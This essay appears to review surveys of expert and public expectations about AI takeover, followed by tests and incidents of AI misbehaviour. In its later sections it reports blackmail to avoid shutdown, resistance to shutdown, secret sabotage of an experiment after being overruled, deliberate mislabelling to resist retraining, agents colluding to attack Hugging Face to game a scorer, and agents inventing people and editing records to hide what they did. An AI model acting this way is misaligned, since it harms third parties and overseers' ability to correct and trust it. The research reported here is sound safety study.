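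On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reproduces the post and some of the responses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Ball thought Musk meant that people were building a successor species. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) called the idea successionism. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk had recast an old warning while keeping his concerns about safety.

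The words fit either reading. A computer doesn't delete its bootloader, so the metaphor allows for people to survive, but it leaves them no further role, and the measure of success doesn't include them. Earlier in the year, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) that Musk seemed content for conscious, intelligent AIs to continue whether or not humans did.

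Musk's later comments count against the harshest reading. *马斯克最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that, in an interview released on 1 December, he said people may be only a boot program but he was still on the human team. *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that he wanted both biological and digital intelligence to expand, and thought hardy humans could be a safeguard if digital systems proved fragile.

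Musk is much less hopeful about control. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him telling the biographer Walter Isaacson that it is hard to imagine humans in control if there is a million times more digital than biological intelligence, "so I hope the AI is nice to us". He recorded that conversation in August, so it can't be a clarification of the October post, although it came out two weeks after the post. His forecast has changed less than his attitude to it. In 2014 he thought people were probably a bootloader and regretted it, and in 2026 he described how a bootloader might succeed. In 2018 he wanted people to keep up with AI, but the hope he expressed to Isaacson depends on AI's goodwill.

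## What experts and the public expect and want

Surveys show, at least roughly, what most researchers and voters believe and want from AI, which Musk's well-known views can't. These beliefs and preferences affect elections and laws whether or not the beliefs are right. Surveys don't measure how likely a scenario is, because thousands of people can share a mistake.

### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

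Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the publication of *AI 2027* and the break-in at Hugging Face.

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main results of a survey by AI Impacts. In 2023, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. A minority gave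 very high figures, which raised the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

This question is close to one about AI takeover, since it covers a permanent loss of power as well as death. But a researcher who answered 10 per cent may have been thinking of a virus, an AI seizing power or a dictator with an obedient AI, and we can't tell which from the number.

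When AI Impacts asked researchers about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 per cent said the spread of false information was a substantial or extreme concern, and about 70 per cent said the same of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. Fewer, 46 per cent, said so of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

The researchers were also evenly divided on the pace of development. A faster pace would make 34 per cent most optimistic about the next five years, while 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of that summer, but the gap could also exist because the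 two surveys asked different researchers different questions.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns researchers different versions of its extinction question to see how much the wording matters. Its *FAQ* lists three versions, one about future AI advances in general, one about people's inability to control advanced AI, and one about AI advances in the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The median answer was 5 per cent for AI advances in general but 10 per cent for loss of control, although the first version includes every disaster covered by the second. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in forecasters, who rated a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations as more likely than a break in relations for any reason.

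The researchers' dates are even less consistent. In 2024 they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could do every occupation, their date for a 50 per cent chance was 2098, even though occupations consist of tasks.

The format of the answer can affect people's estimates more than the question does. The FAQ discusses a 2023 experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that nobody knows which format better reflects what people think. Both points are fair, but the result still makes it hard to treat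 the difference between 5 and 10 per cent as meaningful.

Researchers may also mention extinction mainly because someone asks about it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked people who had published AI papers, in an open question, what one thing about AI worried them most. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and about 4 per cent named the concentration of power. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent. The paper concludes that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and it criticises AI Impacts for asking people to estimate the probability of catastrophe at all.

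The two surveys don't contradict each other. A person can think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster this century and still worry most about the fake videos already appearing. The open question is the better guide to what researchers would like governments to work on first. But it can't show that the other 97 per cent think the risk is negligible, because nobody asked them how large they think it is.

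Even careful forecasters can misreport what their survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute's report wrongly presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a critic complained, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

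### Who replies

Most researchers invited to take these surveys do not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, while AI Impacts gives 4 per cent for the same survey. The team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire. The higher rate is based on those 7,595, and the lower one on the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. If AI Impacts used the stricter method for its own 2024 survey, that survey's response rate would fall from 10 to 8 per cent.

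A low rate does no harm if the people who reply think like the people who don't. Suppose a share $q$ of all researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and that they are $r$ times as likely to reply as the others. The share $s$ among the replies is then

$$s = \frac{rq}{rq + (1-q)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{s}{r-(r-1)s}$$

AI Impacts found that 51 per cent of the researchers who replied to its survey were worried. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, a fairly modest difference, the true share across the field would be about 34 per cent.

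AI Impacts has some good evidence that the researchers who answered its 2023 survey hold similar views to those who did not. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid participants, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman machines, and so had little reason to join just to raise the alarm, gave the same median risk, 5 per cent, as everyone else.

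This check can't detect researchers who stay away because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 survey and declined to answer it. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and some asked people to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. AI Impacts later asked people who had declined to explain why, but only a dozen did, far too few to show how common Dietterich's attitude is. The 2024 sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish much less at these conferences.

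Selection can have a large effect on survey answers when people choose to attend an event about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers asked an audience at Harvard a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the figure for researchers in 2023. The organisers had also changed the wording and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but these changes seem unlikely to explain most of the difference.

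### Why experts and trained forecasters differ

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the forecasts of experts with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes its tournament on existential risks, held from June to October 2022, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the medians. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its newer panel about the same kind of catastrophe. The overall medians for that panel come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, and the figure for smaller disasters comes from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

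| Event | Asked in | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2022 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2022 | 12% | 2.1% |
| The same | 2026 | 5% | 2.4% |
| The same, by 2050 | 2026 | 2% | 0.88% |
| The same, by 2030 | 2026 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 2026 | 62% | 70% |

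The gap between the groups is much smaller in 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 2025 panel had 277 experts, including 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. There were only 58 superforecasters.

Superforecasters worry less than experts about AI, even though in 2026 they expected slightly faster progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work was 2047, against 2050 for the experts (both assuming that it arrives this century). They also thought a serious accident or attack more likely, as the last row of the table shows. They differ from the experts over whether a disaster would grow until it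 killed hundreds of millions of people. Some panel members wrote that smaller disasters would push governments to act before one grew that large.

Both groups think the risk depends on how fast AI progresses. The median expert puts the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The experts also see a danger from people who control AI. They give about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

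The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI risk to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so a takeover that left people alive in a thriving economy would not have counted. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either estimate. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the sceptics' estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong and which harms should count.

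Neither the experts nor the superforecasters are obviously right. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, which raises the experts' estimates. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that could be scored within a few years. They probably start from how often similar events have happened, and human extinction has never happened. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in its 2022 tournament, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated how well AI would do on three standard tests by June 2025. That is a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but it is very weak evidence about which group is right about catastrophe.

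### Elon University's questions about agency

Elon University in North Carolina and the Pew Research Center asked about human agency more directly in the summer of 2022. They asked 540 technology specialists whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed so that people could easily control most of the decisions these systems help them make. Fifty-six per cent said no. The organisers invited people they knew of rather than drawing a random sample, so the 56 per cent describes only those 540 people.

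In late 2023 the university asked more than 300 experts to describe how AI would have changed life by 2040, and what people would gain and lose. The result is mostly short essays. They are useful for finding possibilities that a questionnaire would miss, such as an AI that refuses an unlawful order, but counting how many essays share a view would mainly reflect whom the university invited.

A third round, published in 2025, covered twelve human traits. On balance, the experts expected AI to damage nine of them by 2035, including people's sense of agency, but to improve decision-making. People can make better decisions and have less control over them, as when a health minister always follows excellent advice. In 2026, 58 per cent of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions. The panel's members of the public were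 split, with 37 per cent expecting improvement and 39 per cent decline.

### Public fear of losing control

Cave and Dihal drew four hopes and four fears about AI from fiction. With Kate Coughlan, they surveyed about 1,000 people in the United Kingdom on all eight and published the results in 2019, several years before ChatGPT. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. Many felt unable to influence how AI developed, because they thought that companies or governments would decide or that technology simply advances.

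In a YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 per cent that it would destroy humanity (cited in SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

The answer "somewhat likely" probably overstates how likely people think extinction is. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median answer was 35 per cent. Yahoo polled different people and its question had no deadline, but it is hard to believe that half the population expects extinction when the median estimate for a much smaller disaster is about one in three. Many people may tick "somewhat likely" to show that they are worried.

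The Future of Life Institute also polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on this issue, and in the same month it published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Yahoo poll points in the same direction, but the 64 per cent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would welcome superintelligence after good safety tests, and campaigners can easily present them all as supporters of a ban. The AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, combined two answers in the same way when it found that 83 per cent wanted to regulate or slow AI. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the institute also found that 65 per cent wanted American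 companies to pace themselves even without an agreement with China.

Results vary as much between samples of the public as between samples of experts. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked nearly the same question in 2026, 57.5 per cent of experts and 42 per cent of the public expected a positive effect. The public's higher figure seems more likely to come from differences between the surveys than from Americans becoming more hopeful, which little else from that year suggests. People who volunteer for a long forecasting survey may be unusual, or the choice of answers may have differed.

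Fear of extinction doesn't seem to motivate people to do much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items about AI in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing.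 Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item after reading about existential risk, compared with the control group. The early results are from February 2024 for the first two rows and May 2024 for the others. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, since testing enough outcomes will produce some effects by chance.

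| Rating | Early result | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

A distraction effect would appear as negative numbers in the last three rows. Only one number there is negative, and that effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In every group, people also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

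This is good evidence against the claim that frightening stories make readers care less about present harms, at least in the minutes after reading them. The critics could still be right about institutions. Parliamentary committees have limited meeting time and newspapers have limited space, so discussion of extinction might crowd out discussion of bias there even if every reader worries about both. Testing that would require a study of agendas and budgets.

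### AI in government

Pollsters have asked less about guardianship. In June 2025 Pew gave about 5,000 American adults a list of possible uses of AI. Large majorities accepted AI for forecasting the weather or detecting fraud, but about six in ten thought it should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country.

Other polls have found more support for giving AI a role in government. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, which covered eleven countries including China and the United States, 51 per cent of European respondents said they would replace some members of parliament with an algorithm. About four in ten American voters under 40 supported giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy in a late 2025 poll by the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank that is critical of the idea.

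It isn't clear how far these polls disagree. Pew's respondents could reject AI by ticking "no role" in a list of jobs, while the Madrid question offered a way to get rid of politicians, which is popular in itself. The Heartland poll left out older voters. None of the three questions specified whether people could overrule the AI or take back its authority, and many respondents might accept an AI only if parliament could dismiss it.

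### Brain implants

Pollsters have asked less about merger than about the other scenarios. The AI Impacts results, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 questions on catastrophe and timelines, and the 2025 public polls on losing control all leave it out. Probably the most detailed survey is from November 2021, when Pew asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56 per cent thought it would be a bad idea, and 78 per cent would not want a chip themselves.

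Support for such chips depended heavily on their purpose. Most people supported using them to help paralysed patients move, and a smaller majority supported using them to treat mental decline in old age. 59 per cent said the chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, which suggests that many people object partly to losing the choice to undo a merger.

Pew asked these questions more than two years before Neuralink first implanted its device in a patient, so opinion may have changed. Pew also asked about making the brain faster, not about sharing its decisions with an AI. Reliance on software is even harder to poll, because pollsters would have to ask people whether they had stopped checking the software's answers.

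## Tests and incidents in which AI systems acted against instructions

Researchers study what AI systems would do if they had a chance to gain power by giving an AI such a chance in a simulation, or by investigating cases in which AIs did something nobody had authorised. These methods come closer to an answer than surveys, which can't show how AIs would act.

### Blackmail at a simulated company

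In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent harms the organisation it works for to protect itself or its goal. Each AI handled email for an invented company. In one example described by VentureBeat, Claude learned from the messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and that the company would shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

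According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time in a text-only version of the test. Fortune (2025) gives the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These rates don't predict how often an office assistant would blackmail someone, because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the AI few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

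The Jerusalem Post reports that models often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm and behaved worse when they concluded that the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was knowingly playing along with a fiction, although a model acting out a story may also write that the story is real.

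### Palisade's shutdown tests

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. The team counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

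Clearer instructions greatly reduced how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to shut down even if this interrupted its task, and 2 per cent of the time when told that this instruction took priority over all others. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user writes to it. Developers usually put their most important rules there.

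The models might have been confused, since they had orders both to finish the problems and to let themselves be stopped. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on three models. Resistance disappeared when they told the models how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them and that they would be wiped out. A model with a drive to survive should have resisted harder, so this is good evidence that these models had no such drive.

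The argument about instrumental goals doesn't require AIs to have a survival instinct. Russell's coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. The models Palisade tested behaved much like the robot while their instructions were unclear but, unlike the robot, stopped resisting once they had clear orders. Thorstad argues that the test shows little about whether AIs would resist shutdown during a catastrophe, because it involved one harmless task and most of the resistance came from Grok 4.

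A newer test, *ShutdownMod* (2026), gives seven models a shutdown request while they work on software. It measures whether they comply, not whether they would try to prevent anyone from making the request. Prevention matters more for a takeover, because an AI that could stop people from making the request would never have to disobey it.

### Training on stories about AI

The models might also have been acting out a familiar story, since AIs in fiction often fight their own shutdown. Even if so, the behaviour can still cause harm, because an AI playing a villain with access to a real email account will send real emails.

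*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to use. The researchers think the model therefore hadn't learned how to behave as an agent, treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story, and did what it expected a fictional AI to do. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

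To check this explanation, they trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that the training helped, but it doesn't establish that stories about badly behaved AIs caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

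In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four small language models from scratch on similar web text but varied what that text said about AI. They gave each model 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI with bad aims, for example by letting it gain resources or avoid shutdown. They based one dilemma on Agent-4's decision in *AI 2027* to make its successor loyal to itself.

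The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The team wrote extra documents for the dilemmas in the middle column, but not for those in the last column, and added them to the training text of two of the models.

| Training text | Dilemmas that the extra documents covered | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
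| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI clearly affected these models. Extra accounts of bad behaviour raised the rate by only six points, and only on the dilemmas they covered. Accounts of good behaviour had a far larger effect, including on dilemmas they didn't cover. The filter removed harmless discussion of AI as well as stories about evil robots, so we can't tell from the second row how much of the effect came from fiction.

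Companies train their models further before release to make them safe and helpful. When Tice and colleagues did this and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the one also given good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. The model given extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what we would expect if bad examples were self-fulfilling. Bad examples did have a lasting effect in some versions where the team added them late in training.

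Takeover stories may therefore make AIs slightly more likely to behave like the AIs in them, which supports a weak version of Finn's claim. The evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones, and these models chose between two written answers instead of acting.

### Newer models in simulations

The Next Web (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that no Claude model since October 2025 has blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. This is progress, but a model can pass the test without being safe elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero by training it on scenarios similar to the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

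Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested for other failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, an AI runs experiments for an AI company and objects to one that it thinks would stop a model from withdrawing consent. The project leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run it made the experiment do nothing and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

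Open interference is much less dangerous because the team can reverse it. But in both cases the AI overruled people who had heard and rejected its objection, when it could have refused to help.

Another experiment comes closer to showing an AI protecting its own values. Claude models had to label transcripts in which another Claude had refused an order, for example to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the models were warned that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4 per cent. When the team reversed the consequence but kept the same transcripts, the rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 per cent. With the original warning and an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time.

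Many people would agree with Claude about surveillance. But an AI that protects good values from its trainers would probably protect mistaken values in the same way, making them harder for people to correct.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the situation. In a simulated fraud, a company's founder asked an AI to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it warned the investors from the founder's own laptop after he had told it to stop. This inconsistency doesn't suggest a model with a hidden plan. Lynch and colleagues set out to find failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so their figures can't be used to rank companies or predict how often such failures happen in ordinary use. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test.

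### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AIs can find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents, and on 8 July one of them started a message board.

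METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI with a third from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July and copied private material.

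The agents seem to have done all this to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got them. They spent days looking for ways to fool that check, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

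OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, gives a slightly different motive, that the agents thought Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. METR's account is probably better on this point because it draws on the agents' messages and written reasoning. But the investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In both accounts, the agents were trying to succeed at a task people had given them.

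The agents exchanged tips and also gave each other assignments. One became an organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway, though at least one judged it malicious and stayed out.

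Training may explain some of this. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research system, to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training runs since May, beginning with a request for a missing file. The July agents came from a model that OpenAI was training in that period, and they may have learned during training that other agents could be useful.

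### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Two weeks later, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller incident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

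In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI thinks the agents were trying to solve the challenge. An error in the instructions made some of them conclude that no permitted solution existed, but others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or told them not to. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents understood that the people were real.

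The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. That explains how the attacks were possible, and the agents' job was to break into things, but none of this explains why an agent would invent people to win an argument with a stranger.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs. This rate probably overstates how often it would misbehave independently, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

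These were not the only incidents. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### How the findings compare with a takeover

An AI takeover would need several abilities and tendencies together, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Premise | Observed so far? |
|---|---|
| AIs act outside their instructions | Yes, in simulations and in real incidents |
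| AIs coordinate without permission | Yes, about 1,200 agents over several days |
| AIs resist shutdown | Yes, in tests, but clear instructions mostly prevented it in Palisade's |
| AIs keep aims of their own over a long time | Not clearly; Claude's labels show an attempt to protect values |
| AIs hold power against people who try to remove them | No |

In both incidents the AIs' aims came from their tasks, and activity on the OpenAI agents' message board fell sharply as their runs ended. But on 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. A group of AIs could therefore build on its predecessors' work for some time, even if no single AI kept an aim beyond its own task.

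The agents' control over other people's computers lasted days at most. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of discovering the problem. OpenAI took much longer. It shut down a compromised system on 5 July and repaired the flaws it knew about, but agents in new runs found another way out within days. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version of the models involved.

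People could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it.

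## How far people and institutions already hand decisions to AI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took a power nobody had given them. People also hand decisions to AI willingly, and both guardianship and gradual disempowerment would grow from this everyday delegation. Three drivers following satellite navigation may make exactly the same turns but delegate in different ways. The first knows the town and follows the directions for convenience. The second could no longer find the way alone and so depends on the device. The third works for a delivery company that penalises drivers who leave the route, so the company has transferred authority over the route to the software.

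### Personal advice from Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were losing control of their own judgments. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models, not people, read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for three risks on a scale from "none" to "severe".

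- Distorted beliefs: Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up, for example by agreeing that a technical glitch proves a conspiracy against the user.
- Distorted value judgments: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Distorted actions: Claude writes the messages or makes the choices in personal matters, and the user appears to follow them word for word.

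Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, Claude's most common use.

These ratings measure the potential for harm, and signs of actual harm were rarer still. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". The true figures could be higher, because most people who regret a message probably don't go back and tell Claude.

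The rates could also be too high, because severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate would inflate them. If the rating model wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe distortions of belief, about two thirds of the cases it reported would be mistakes. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale over 95 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to compare conversations about relationships with those about software, but not to trust the exact percentages.

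The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users had acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted a false belief. This makes sense, since people who believe something false don't know that it is false. User approval is therefore a poor test of whether an AI is looking after someone well.

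The share of rated conversations with these problems rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Under the study's definition, someone who always follows advice that is accurate and fits their values is not disempowered, even if they could no longer manage without it. The researchers rated reliance separately, and in the most extreme conversations users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. But they examined each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was becoming more reliant.

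### Doctors working without AI again

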